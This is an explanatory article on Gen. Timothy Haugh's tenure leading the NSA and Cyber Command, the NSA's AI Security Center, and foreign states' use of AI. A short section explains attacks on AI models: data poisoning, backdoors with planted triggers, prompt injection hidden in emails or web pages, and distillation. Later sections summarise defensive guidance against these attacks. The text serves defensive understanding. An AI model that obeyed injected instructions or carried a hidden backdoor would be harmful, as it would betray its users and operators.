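# Gen. Timothy Haugh on securing AI and on adversaries' use of AI

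## Haugh's career, the two offices he held and his dismissal

Timothy D. Haugh is a retired US Air Force general who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command from 2 February 2024 to 3 April 2025. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Cyber Command is the military command that conducts and defends against operations in computer networks. In both roles he spoke to Congress and at conferences about how to keep foreign states from stealing or sabotaging American artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how those states use AI, and how US cyber forces should use it.

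Haugh rose through intelligence and network operations. According to his official biography, the Department of War's *General Timothy D. Haugh*, he received a degree in Russian studies and an officer's commission in 1991, then took a course in signals intelligence. From 2007 to 2009 he commanded a network warfare squadron at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA and Cyber Command have their headquarters. In June 2018 he took over the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of Cyber Command that works against foreign hackers who threaten the country itself. He led the Sixteenth Air Force, the Air Force's cyber and information warfare organisation, from October 2019 to August 2022, and then became deputy commander of Cyber Command.

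President Joe Biden nominated Haugh in May 2023 to succeed Gen. Paul Nakasone, who had held both posts since 2018. Two senators held up the vote over matters unrelated to Haugh's fitness. Tommy Tuberville, a Republican, was blocking senior military promotions to protest a Pentagon policy on travel for abortions. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wanted the NSA to say publicly, yes or no, whether it bought Americans' location data and web browsing records. On 30 November, in *Nomination of Lieutenant General Timothy Haugh*, Wyden (2023) told the Senate that the public had a right to know whether the agency was getting around the constitutional limits on searches. In a second statement under the same title, on 19 December, Wyden (2023) withdrew his objection because the information had arrived. Tuberville dropped the last of his holds, and the Senate confirmed Haugh that day by a unanimous voice vote,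 according to The Record's *Senate confirms Biden's pick for Cyber Command, NSA*. In January 2024, Sen. Ron Wyden's office (2024) announced that the hold had won public confirmation that the NSA buys Americans' internet records.

### The NSA, Cyber Command and the dual hat

The NSA is an intelligence agency. It collects and analyses communications and other electronic signals from around the world for the military and the rest of the government. Its director also has a protective duty as National Manager for national security systems, the government networks that handle classified, military or intelligence work. Cyber Command is a fighting organisation, and Haugh (2024), in *Posture Statement of General Timothy D. Haugh*, gave it four missions:

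- defending the country against hackers who threaten critical infrastructure or elections;
- defending the Defense Department's own networks;
- supplying cyber options for the plans of other military commands;
- working with allies to make the department's cyber forces more effective.

One officer has led both the NSA and Cyber Command since the command began in 2010, an arrangement known as the dual hat. An intelligence agency with hidden access to a foreign network usually wants to keep listening, while a military command may want to use the same access to shut something down, which gives the access away. The case for the dual hat is that a single leader can weigh these aims against each other and move people and knowledge between the two staffs. Haugh's example was the China Outcomes Group, a joint team that oversees work against Chinese cyber threats. Another joint team, the Elections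 Security Group, coordinated the defence of the 2024 elections against foreign interference. The standing objection is that the two jobs are too much for one person.

In 2022 the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence commissioned a study of whether the NSA and Cyber Command should keep sharing one leader. Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led it. Accounts differ on how strongly the study favored the existing arrangement. Dunford's four-member group took no position for or against a split, according to anonymous sources in The Record's *Review of NSA, Cyber Command leadership structure ends without official recommendation*, though its assessment leaned towards keeping the arrangement. Nakasone (2023), in *Posture Statement of General Paul Nakasone*, quoted the study as finding "substantial benefits that present compelling evidence for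 retaining the existing structure". He added in his own words that success would be "more costly and less decisive" under two leaders. A year later Haugh told the Senate that the study had concluded this, using the same phrase. Matishak's *One leader for Cyber Command, NSA has 'substantial benefits,' report says* notes that the review was still unpublished when Nakasone testified, so the phrase may also appear there, but on the public evidence it is Nakasone's. Haugh also told the senators that the defense secretary, the intelligence director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had since decided to keep the dual hat.

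### Reading a general's public testimony

Much of what Haugh said about AI in office comes from posture statements and the hearings around them. A posture statement is a military commander's annual written testimony to Congress on threats, forces and plans. Haugh's April 2024 statement covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in turn, then criminals and terrorist groups, and lists what the command did in 2023 and what it wants to do next. Only a small part of it is about AI.

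Such a document is limited in what it can show because it is unclassified, and the fuller discussion happens in closed session. The 2024 text marks each paragraph with a "U" for unclassified. At one hearing with Nakasone and two other intelligence officials, a House subcommittee chairman asked the witnesses to keep their opening remarks short to leave more time for the closed session. If Haugh does not mention a particular theft or AI tool in open testimony, he may not know of it or may be unable to discuss it.

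The other limit is the audience, because a posture statement goes to the people who write the command's budget and grant its legal powers. In his, Haugh thanks Congress for control over more than $2 billion in spending and argues for new hiring and purchasing authority. A commander in that position has reason to stress the threats his organisation is equipped to meet, and little reason to dwell on its failures.

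### "Cybersecurity for AI and AI for cybersecurity"

Haugh divided the subject most clearly in June 2024 at TechNet Cyber, an annual conference in Baltimore for the military and its suppliers. He said the NSA and Cyber Command have "two lenses when we talk AI: cybersecurity for AI and AI for cybersecurity". *U.S. Cyber Command Leans on the Artificial Intelligence Security Center* (2024), published by the conference's organiser, AFCEA, records his explanation of each.

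The first half concerns protecting AI itself. A trained model consists of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without paying to build it. An intruder could also corrupt the data a model learns from, or tamper with a system that a government office or weapons maker relies on. Haugh spoke of guarding the country's "competitive advantage in AI" against foreign cyber attacks. The NSA's AI Security Center, which Nakasone announced in September 2023, is responsible for this work.

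The second half concerns the use of AI as a cybersecurity tool. AI can search network traffic for signs of an intruder, or code for flaws, faster than human analysts can. Haugh wanted it to improve the "full spectrum" of the two organisations' cybersecurity capabilities, and Cyber Command had its own AI Task Force to bring AI into daily operations.

The two lenses simplify the subject. "Cybersecurity" suggests defense, but Cyber Command also plans attacks, and in his posture statement two months earlier Haugh had promised AI for every kind of cyber mission. Foreign states' own use of AI does not clearly fit under either lens. Haugh addressed it separately in the same speech, when he listed countering AI threats among his command's priorities.

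### The dismissal of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, Laura Loomer, a far-right activist who held no government post, met President Donald Trump in the Oval Office. Steakin and Faulders (2025), in *Loomer, far-right activist, urged Trump to remove NSA director and others*, reported for ABC News that she brought printed files on officials she considered disloyal and urged the president to remove Haugh and others. Their account of the meeting relies on anonymous sources. The Marshall Independent's *Trump fires several national security officials deemed insufficiently loyal* (2025) also cites anonymous sources in reporting that the vice president, the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the head of presidential personnel attended. Trump confirmed to reporters the next day that he had met Loomer and that she had made recommendations.

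Haugh lost both posts on Thursday 3 April. Senior military leaders had no advance notice, according to unnamed officials in AP's *Trump abruptly fires the 4-star general who headed the National Security Agency* (2025). Another anonymous source told AP that the NSA had notified congressional leaders late on Wednesday, which would put the decision within hours of Loomer's visit. The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Rep. Jim Himes and Sen. Mark Warner, confirmed the firing on Thursday night. Wendy Noble, Haugh's civilian deputy at the NSA, also lost her position and, according to unnamed sources, moved to a Pentagon office. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, thanked Haugh for "decades of service" but gave no reason for the dismissal. The White House did not answer questions.

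Loomer did give a reason on Friday, when she wrote on X that Haugh and Noble had "been disloyal to President Trump" and thanked the president for accepting her "vetting materials". Her evidence was that Biden had appointed Haugh and that Gen. Mark Milley had "hand picked" him. Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs at the time of the nomination, later became an outspoken critic of Trump. The Hill's *5 things to know about Laura Loomer and Trump's national security purge* reproduces a post in which she wrote, "And thus, he was referred for firing."

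This is weak evidence of disloyalty. Myre (2025) pointed out for NPR that recommending officers for senior posts was part of the chairman's job, and AP's reporters noted that Milley could have advised on dozens of such nominations. Haugh had also received his second and third stars in 2019, during Trump's first term.

Trump's remarks that week were about other firings, at the National Security Council, the White House staff for foreign and defence policy. He denied that Loomer had anything to do with those and said, "I listen to everybody, and then I make a decision." He had not commented on Haugh when AP published its report. CBS News' *Gen. Timothy Haugh, head of NSA and Cyber Command, is fired* gives the fullest account of motives, all of it from anonymous sources. They said that Loomer played a role, that others around Trump had also pushed for the removal, and that Haugh's perceived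 closeness to Milley counted against him. They added that the administration was considering separating the NSA from Cyber Command. That would have been a policy reason for removing him, but the administration later nominated a single officer for both jobs. None of these accounts connects the dismissal with anything Haugh had said or done about AI.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to Haugh's removal at a House subcommittee hearing on 16 May, according to Rev's transcript, *Cyber Defense and Warfare Hearing*. The chairman, Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican and former Air Force general, called Haugh the most cyber-experienced officer ever to hold the position. Bacon said the removal "served absolutely no national security interest" and did for Russia, China, Iran and North Korea what they could not do for themselves. The senior Democrat, Ro Khanna, thanked Bacon for his candour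 and called Haugh "an extraordinary public servant" who had often briefed the committee. Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat and retired Army colonel, said it was "completely unacceptable" to fire a commander "solely at the request of a nut like Laura Loomer", though the evidence does not establish that her request was the only reason. Bacon and Khanna also warned the Pentagon that the armed services committees of both chambers opposed ending the dual hat.

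In June the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, defended the dismissal by citing the president's authority. Defense One's *Hegseth says chief of naval operations nomination is coming 'in due time'* (2025) reports that he told the House Armed Services Committee that senior officers "serve at the pleasure of the president". Bacon accepted the legal point but answered that the dismissed officers still deserved an explanation. He added that the military had groomed Haugh for the job for over a decade and would need a year or two to prepare anyone else.

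Sen. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, raised the firing again on 18 June before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025). Hegseth told her that removals at that level were ultimately his decision, and that the president deserved the commanders he thought would best equip him for the mission. He declined to say whether he had discussed Haugh with Loomer beforehand, and he named no fault in Haugh's performance. Most press reports, however, describe the firing as Trump's act, so it remains publicly unsettled who made the decision.

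Haugh did not respond until after he retired. In CBS News' *Ousted NSA head Gen. Tim Haugh on his firing* (2025), he said he was "absolutely not" disloyal and had worked every day to meet "the expectations of the president". The White House did not answer the programme's questions about why he was fired.

### The succession, and Haugh since 2025

Lt. Gen. William Hartman, Haugh's deputy at Cyber Command, became acting head of both organisations on the day of the firing and ran them for almost a year. The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd, an Army general, on 10 March 2026, and he took over six days later. *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, which contains his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, lists him as the nominee for both offices, so one officer continued to hold both posts despite speculation that the arrangement would end. A commander's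 testimony on AI from May 2025 is therefore Hartman's, and testimony from the summer of 2026 is Rudd's.

Georgetown University's *Timothy Haugh* lists him as a distinguished fellow in its Security Studies Program, and the Aspen Security Forum's *Timothy Dean Haugh* lists him as founder of a venture called The Haugh Way. The Harry Walker Agency, his speakers' bureau, says in *General Tim Haugh* that he advises Ballistic Ventures, which invests in cybersecurity companies, and offers talks on cybersecurity in the age of AI. He can speak more freely than he could in uniform, but he now has a commercial interest in how seriously companies take the threats he describes.

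## Protecting American AI from theft and sabotage

### What an attacker can steal or damage

An AI company's most valuable secrets are the weights of its finished models and the know-how behind them, such as training methods and the lessons of failed experiments. A foreign state can try to steal both by hacking the company's network or recruiting one of its employees. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) also lists research collaborations and investment schemes among the methods that competitors have historically used to collect American science.

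A rival can also copy many of a model's abilities without breaking in. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. To distil someone else's model, a competitor needs only accounts, often many of them, and the traffic can look like a heavy customer's.

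Attackers can sabotage a model through data poisoning, which means adding false or misleading examples to its training data so that it learns the wrong thing. With the same access, they can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger they chose.

Other attacks target a model already in use. An outsider may get it to repeat private material from its training data by asking the right questions. Prompt injection hijacks a model by hiding instructions in text it will read, such as an email or a web page. A user may also ask the model for help with something harmful, such as breaking into a network.

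### The origin of the AI Security Center

Nakasone was warning companies about theft before the center existed. In spring 2023 he told a House subcommittee that the NSA had stressed to a number of US companies that they needed to secure their AI work, "because this will be a target of our adversaries". He did not name China, but according to Defense One's *The NSA Is Warning AI Startups*, he often called it the top state threat to American intellectual property.

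That year the NSA also reviewed its own future use of AI. Nakasone said the review found a "clear need" to focus on AI security. According to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023), the review also identified the theft and sabotage of models as a major national security challenge. Nakasone announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington.

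The new center brought together work the NSA had been doing in several places. Nakasone put it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA office that works with private companies against foreign hackers. He argued that the job suited the NSA because it already protected national security systems and had close ties to the defense industrial base, the companies that supply and do research for the military. Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reports that he defined AI security as keeping systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", protecting them from digital attack, and stopping foreign actors from stealing them. Nakasone did not say how large the center would be or who would run it.

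Haugh expected adversaries to "begin to explore and exploit vulnerabilities" in American and allied AI systems, but he cited no case in which one had already done so.

### Haugh's account of the center

Haugh took over the center with the rest of the NSA four months later. At TechNet Cyber in June 2024, where he set out his "two lenses", he said the center "will detect and counter threats", strengthen partnerships, and develop and share good practice. He was still using the future tense nine months after the launch. AFCEA also quotes him as saying that "we must learn how to protect" the country's advantage in AI, which suggests the NSA did not yet have a settled method.

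He was more specific at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in Washington that September. He said the NSA could provide value through "the protection of intellectual property" and by "defending those models to ensure that they're being used properly". The first phrase means preventing theft. The second is vaguer, since it could refer to a model that an intruder has hijacked or to a user who asks a working model for help with an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* also reports him as saying in the speech that the center was "paying dividends", but those words are the department's paraphrase, and it gives no example.

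In his prepared statement to a House subcommittee on 11 April 2024, *Opening Statement of General Timothy D. Haugh*, Haugh (2024) discussed China, the defense industrial base, recruitment and the surveillance law that Congress was then deciding whether to renew. He did not mention AI or the center, even though the center published its first guidance four days later. His known public remarks on protecting AI while in office therefore come mainly from the two conferences, and most of the detail comes from his staff and from documents.

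### From intelligence to warnings

The NSA describes the center's goal as defending the nation's AI through "Intel-Driven collaboration" with industry, universities and other agencies. The intelligence comes from the NSA's main business, intercepting foreign communications, so the agency may learn that hackers are interested in an AI company before the company does. But AI companies run their own networks, so the warning is useful only if it reaches them in a form they can act on.

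Kristina Walter, who ran the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center under Haugh, told The Washington Times (2024) at the Billington summit that her office had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years. For AI, it was forming fewer partnerships, with "big frontier companies", the developers of the most advanced models. The NSA would tell these companies what it knew about states targeting or misusing AI so that they could disrupt the activity. Walter would not name the companies. She said her team had not dealt with Nakasone in his role on the board of OpenAI, which he joined after he retired.

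A colleague, Jami Wise of the NSA's China Strategy Center, gave a non-AI example of how such a partnership works. The NSA knew that hackers were targeting a product made by one partner company. It bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine while working with four companies to reduce the danger.

Companies might worry that working with the NSA would make them targets, but Walter said foreign states were already attacking them because of their importance. She added that the partnerships were not part of American offensive operations and that companies could do what they wanted with the information. That freedom probably makes it easier for companies to join, but it also means the center cannot make them fix a weakness.

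### The April 2024 guidance

The center also advises organisations that it does not work with directly. Its first publication was the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), released on 15 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Launches Guidance for Secure AI Deployment*. The center wrote it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2024) said in its press release that the guidance was meant for owners of national security systems and defense companies that run AI built by someone else.

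The agencies called model weights "a particularly critical component to protect", because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. They advised limiting access to a few privileged users, under a two-person rule, so that no employee can copy the weights alone. They also advised operators to encrypt the stored files and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a separate tamper-resistant device, so that a thief who took only the files could not read them.

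Encrypting stored files does not fully protect a model's weights, because a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Other controls the agencies recommended help reduce this risk, such as keeping the weights in a vault or an isolated part of the network and switching off hardware connections that the machine does not need. The agencies also recommended protection against side channels, which are physical traces such as power use or radio emissions that can reveal what a machine is processing. The interface through which users reach the model should return as little data as the task allows, because extra detail helps an attacker reconstruct the training data.

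The agencies advised operators to guard against poisoning and backdoors by keeping a catalogue of trusted data sources and, where possible, checking the sources behind models that others have trained. A downloaded model should go first into a secure testing area, where staff can inspect it for malicious code. Digital signatures can confirm where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the training data was clean.

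For a system already in use, the main controls are filtering and monitoring. Operators should screen inputs for prompt injection, log inputs and outputs, and look for frequent or repetitive queries, which can indicate an automated attack. One line recommends watching for attempts to "aggregate inference responses", meaning to collect the model's answers in bulk. Distillation requires this kind of collection, which became a much larger concern two years later.

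The agencies also told operators to assume that an intruder is already inside the system or eventually will be. Operators should therefore be able to cut off all incoming connections at once and return to the last version of the model known to be sound. Outside experts should try to break in before launch.

The agencies acknowledged that much of this is ordinary network security applied to a new kind of software. The advice is sensible but narrow. It does not cover organisations that use AI through another company's service, and it refers readers to separate guidelines from November 2023 for the design and development of models. The developer of a leading model could use the same controls to protect its weights, but such developers were not the main audience. The advice is also voluntary, and the agencies said not all of it would suit every organisation.

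### The testing task of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden gave the center a second kind of work, testing AI models. His memorandum gave the NSA 120 days to develop, through the center, "rapid systematic classified testing" of the models' ability to detect, generate or worsen cyber attacks. The deadline was 21 February 2025, about six weeks before Haugh was dismissed. Because the tests were classified, outsiders can't easily check whether the NSA met the deadline.

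The center was to share AI testing with civilian agencies. The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, was the government's main contact for AI developers and led the unclassified testing, while the Energy Department covered nuclear risks. Developers took part in all of this voluntarily.

These tests measure how much a model could help a hacker, not how well its weights are guarded against theft. They fit Haugh's aim of seeing that models are "used properly" better than his aim of protecting intellectual property. Biden made it government policy to protect American AI from foreign spies, but assigned the search for weak points in the AI supply chain to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and other departments. The center's other explicit task was to help publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses in AI.

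### Evidence of results

In their reported remarks at Billington, neither Haugh nor Walter gave evidence to support the claim of "dividends" from the center. Good evidence would include the number of intrusions the center detected at AI companies, the number of its warnings that led a company to fix a vulnerability, or a case in which its tests changed how a developer released a model. Secrecy is a fair reason for the omission, since describing a foiled theft can reveal how the NSA learned of it.

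The NSA lists one piece of technical guidance that the center published during Haugh's fourteen months as director, in April 2024. A second, on securing the data that AI systems learn from, appeared on 22 May 2025, seven weeks after his removal, so the center probably did at least some of the work on it under him. Walter had said that her team meant to publish advisories jointly with AI companies, but the list names no AI company as a co-author. The list also doesn't show how many organisations followed the advice.

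In September 2026, seventeen months after Haugh left, the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by AI companies based in China. It was the clearest public sign that intelligence was reaching companies. The agencies named six firms, including DeepSeek, and described efforts to extract capabilities from the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

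The advisory supports Nakasone's and Haugh's view that foreign competitors would try to take American AI. It is weak evidence that the center could prevent this, because the campaigns it describes had already taken place on a large scale. The government also seems to have thought the existing exchange of information was insufficient. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that the White House planned to work more with industry, partly by telling AI companies about distillation attempts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Warning companies about threats to their intellectual property had been part of the center's purpose since 2023.

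Public evidence from civilian testing may also be shrinking. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on advanced models.

### The NSA's larger role since 2026

The developments of 2026 were the work of the Trump administration and the NSA's new leaders, Gen. Joshua Rudd and his deputy, Tim Kosiba, and Haugh had no part in them.

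In May officials were debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should evaluate AI models, Defense One (2026) reported. The NSA was already testing Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had held back from full release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump gave the NSA a central role through a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the NSA, the Treasury and CISA develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

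These tests cover a subject close to the one Biden assigned to the center in 2024. The director's power to designate a model is new and drew criticism. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label, which rests on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a company that refuses access after receiving it would be refusing a government that has just judged its model unusually capable of hacking.

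Three days later Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it mainly as an effort to speed up AI use, with protection against foreign theft as a second aim. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA's director and other officials until early October to form partnerships, through the AI Security Center, with companies willing to accept help against theft, including distillation. That help may include joint exercises in attacking AI systems, employee vetting and better protection for data centres. This goes well beyond the exchange of threat information that Walter described in 2024.

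Kosiba stated the agency's goal in August: "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the developer's own service, run a copy on government systems, or obtain one for security tests of classified networks. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. The White House had also told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the testing would not cover all models.

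The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He named no sources and did not identify the models. If he is right, companies are accepting something close to the advance approval that the June order says it does not require.

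VandeHei also described a fear that AI companies' mathematical research, as well as their models, could be stolen. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, and intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the work and finish it. It is unclear whether every company agreed to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic said publicly on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat.

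Rudd is reorganising the NSA around five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported that the changes would begin in October, and a former official expected the new centers to be fully working by January. Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reported that Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out. Nakasone still sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the NSA wants to test. The anonymous officials who spoke to Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The AI Security Center's place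 in the new structure is therefore also uncertain, because Nakasone had put it inside that office.

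## Foreign states' use of AI in cyber and influence operations

### The projection of April 2024

In his April 2024 posture statement, Haugh told the Senate that his command projected that China and Russia would "use artificial intelligence to develop autonomous cyber weapon systems" and so improve their offensive operations. That sentence is his most specific public warning about foreign states' AI, though he did not define such a system, name a program or give a date.

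In the short technology passage that ends with this sentence, Haugh wrote that automation and AI were speeding up many parts of cyber operations. He gave China as his example, citing its investment in AI, cloud computing and 5G mobile networks, its large industrial base, and its "smart cities" programs, which manage urban services with data from cameras and other sensors. In his view, these shaped how China would use data and AI for strategic advantage. He gave no similar account of Russia, although the projection covers both countries.

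Elsewhere in the statement, Haugh wrote "we assess" when he judged that Russia would probably try to influence the 2024 election. Intelligence agencies usually use "assess" for a judgement based on evidence, while "project" suggests a forecast. His sentence should therefore be judged by whether events later moved that way, rather than by whether either country had such a weapon in 2024.

He had been less specific nine months earlier. Haugh (2023), in *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Timothy D. Haugh, USAF*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that China and Russia were pursuing AI for military decision-making, weapons systems and autonomous vehicles. The committee also asked how and when AI might change the cyber threat and information warfare. He replied that AI could be "a disruptive technology change" for cyber operations, but he gave no date and did not discuss information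 warfare.

### What an autonomous cyber weapon would do

Programs that spread by themselves are not new. The Morris Worm disrupted thousands of computers in 1988, but it followed fixed instructions. An autonomous system built on AI would choose its next step from what it found, and would try something else when a step failed. Most intrusions go through similar stages, and AI could speed up each of them:

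| Stage | What the attacker does | Where AI could save time |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns what systems and staff the target has | Sorting large amounts of public and technical information |
| Finding a weakness | Looks for a software flaw or a person to deceive | Reading code for flaws; writing convincing messages in any language |
| Entry | Uses the weakness to get in | Adapting a known method to the target's systems |
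| Movement | Works from the first machine towards the valuable ones | Interpreting an unfamiliar network and choosing a route |
| Effect | Steals data, disrupts something or waits | Picking out the useful files from a large theft |

In his 2023 answers, Haugh focused mainly on the early stages of cyber operations. He wrote that AI could help American operators research vulnerabilities, develop access and exploit flaws. Adversaries could make the same gains.

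Speed helps less when the attacker needs to stay hidden. In a question to Haugh, senators pointed out that spying in computer networks is usually slow and manual because operators take care to avoid detection. A system that tries many things quickly is easier to notice, so it would probably suit a broad campaign or a wartime attack better than a state's effort to keep secret access for years.

China also increasingly has its companies look for vulnerabilities in their own networks, then uses what they find against foreign targets, according to a June 2024 report in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management. The report quoted Haugh, who called China "very aggressive" in a Bloomberg Television interview in Singapore. His quoted remarks do not concern AI, but a model that was good at finding vulnerabilities would give China more of them to use.

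### AI and the 2024 election

An influence operation is a state's covert or deceptive effort to shape opinion in another country. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, can make these operations cheaper and their fakes more convincing.

At his confirmation hearing on 20 July 2023, Haugh told senators that generative AI would make the coming election "slightly different" and that his concern was "foreign use attempting to be a part of our electoral process" (The Washington Times, 2023). TechCentral's *Likely new NSA boss warns of AI dangers* (2023) reports that he also warned of China exporting repressive technologies. This danger is separate from election interference, since a government that buys such tools would use them mainly on its own population.

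In 2018 Haugh co-led the Russia Small Group, which defended that year's midterm elections, and in 2020 he led Cyber Command's side of its joint election group with the NSA. He agreed with Nakasone that protecting elections from foreign influence was a "no fail" mission.

In April 2024 Haugh told the Senate that the joint group had started working on the presidential election well before the primaries. He said that China, Russia and Iran were making more use of social media and state-sponsored disinformation sites. He did not mention AI-made content in the statement, so his clearest known remark on it is still the one from 2023.

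The group's powers were limited. According to The Washington Times (2023), Haugh said at the 2023 hearing that the work started with understanding a foreign threat and sharing the information, then moved to helping defenders, and then to penalizing those responsible. The group could trace a fake video to its foreign makers, warn American agencies or disrupt the makers' networks abroad, but Cyber Command does not conduct operations inside the United States.

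Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, someone released a fake recording in which a candidate seemed to talk with journalists about rigging the vote. It soon proved false and showed signs of AI manipulation, but Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the last 48 hours before polls open. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, described the case to senators, the Washington Examiner (2024) reported.

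In a September 2024 update on the American election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Officials said Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, while Iran had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles, and China was using it to amplify divisive issues but not to sway the result. The officials also thought foreign states still had trouble evading the safeguards in commercial AI tools, building advanced models of their own and getting their content to the right audience.

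One of the best-known Russian fakes of the campaign was a staged video, made without AI, in which a woman falsely accused Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, of a hit-and-run.

Haugh's phrase "slightly different" was therefore about right. AI gave existing influence campaigns more material, but the agencies did not find that it had transformed those campaigns. The agencies did not try to measure whether any of the content changed votes.

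### The hearings of March 2025

Haugh testified at the two annual hearings on worldwide threats, before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 25 March 2025 and the House Intelligence Committee the next day, eight days before his dismissal. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, gave the opening statement for the whole panel at both hearings. She mentioned AI only as one of several industries in which China wanted to compete.

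Much of the time at the hearings went to a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in which senior officials had discussed a coming attack in Yemen. The Atlantic had revealed the chat the day before the first hearing. One of the officials had added the magazine's editor by mistake.

Haugh mentioned AI once in the two public sessions, in reference to American forces. Senator Mike Rounds asked him about "Cyber Command 2.0", a plan to change how the military builds its cyber forces. Haugh said the plan covered how to manage, develop and equip talent, "underpinned by compute and AI", according to Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 1*.

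The Senate's only exchange about foreign AI was between Gabbard and Senator Todd Young. She said that China was seeing "a boom in their generative AI capability" and competing hard with the United States. Young suggested that China could use AI for misinformation, but he asked Haugh about biotechnology. Haugh replied that the agencies were putting more resources into understanding China's investments in that field.

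Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 2* shows that none of Haugh's answers at the House hearing were about AI. Members asked him about the safety of Signal, Chinese hacking, and whether the NSA would classify a similar conversation if it intercepted one from Russia or China. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, said his agency uses AI to sort public information in more than 225 languages and summarise it in English.

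Haugh's most detailed answers were about two Chinese hacking groups, neither of which he connected with AI. Volt Typhoon hides in the networks of American critical infrastructure, and Salt Typhoon spies on telecommunications companies. Haugh said that private companies control 99% of the country's critical infrastructure, so the government has to work through them. Volt Typhoon was discovered after companies noticed odd activity and asked the intelligence agencies for help. When Senator Ted Budd asked about offensive action against the groups, Haugh offered to discuss it in the closed session.

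### Warnings about China after his dismissal

Haugh's best-known warnings since he retired are about pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a network now to disrupt it later. In 2023, before he took command, he had already written that China understood how serious the consequences of a peacetime attack on American infrastructure could be, but that in a conflict such an attack "remains a potential option".

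On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2025, Haugh discussed how Chinese hackers had broken into the public water and electricity utility in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. He argued that they could gain no economic benefit or useful intelligence there, so the access would be valuable only in a crisis or a war. He suggested that no target was too small if China would go after a town like Littleton.

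That argument, as Haugh made it, does not depend on AI. Volt Typhoon got into American networks through patient, mostly manual work, and US agencies said in February 2024 that it had kept access to some of them for at least five years. AI might help China find more such footholds or use many of them at once.

He returned to the subject in March 2026 at RSAC, a cybersecurity conference, alongside three other former heads of the NSA and Cyber Command. CyberScoop's *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping* (2026) reports that he praised the intelligence advantage the government gets from working with companies, but warned that China had built something similar and had pre-positioned itself in critical infrastructure. He also said that, as commander, he had tried to get policymakers to consider more offensive responses, especially where China's actions might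 have effects like those of armed conflict.

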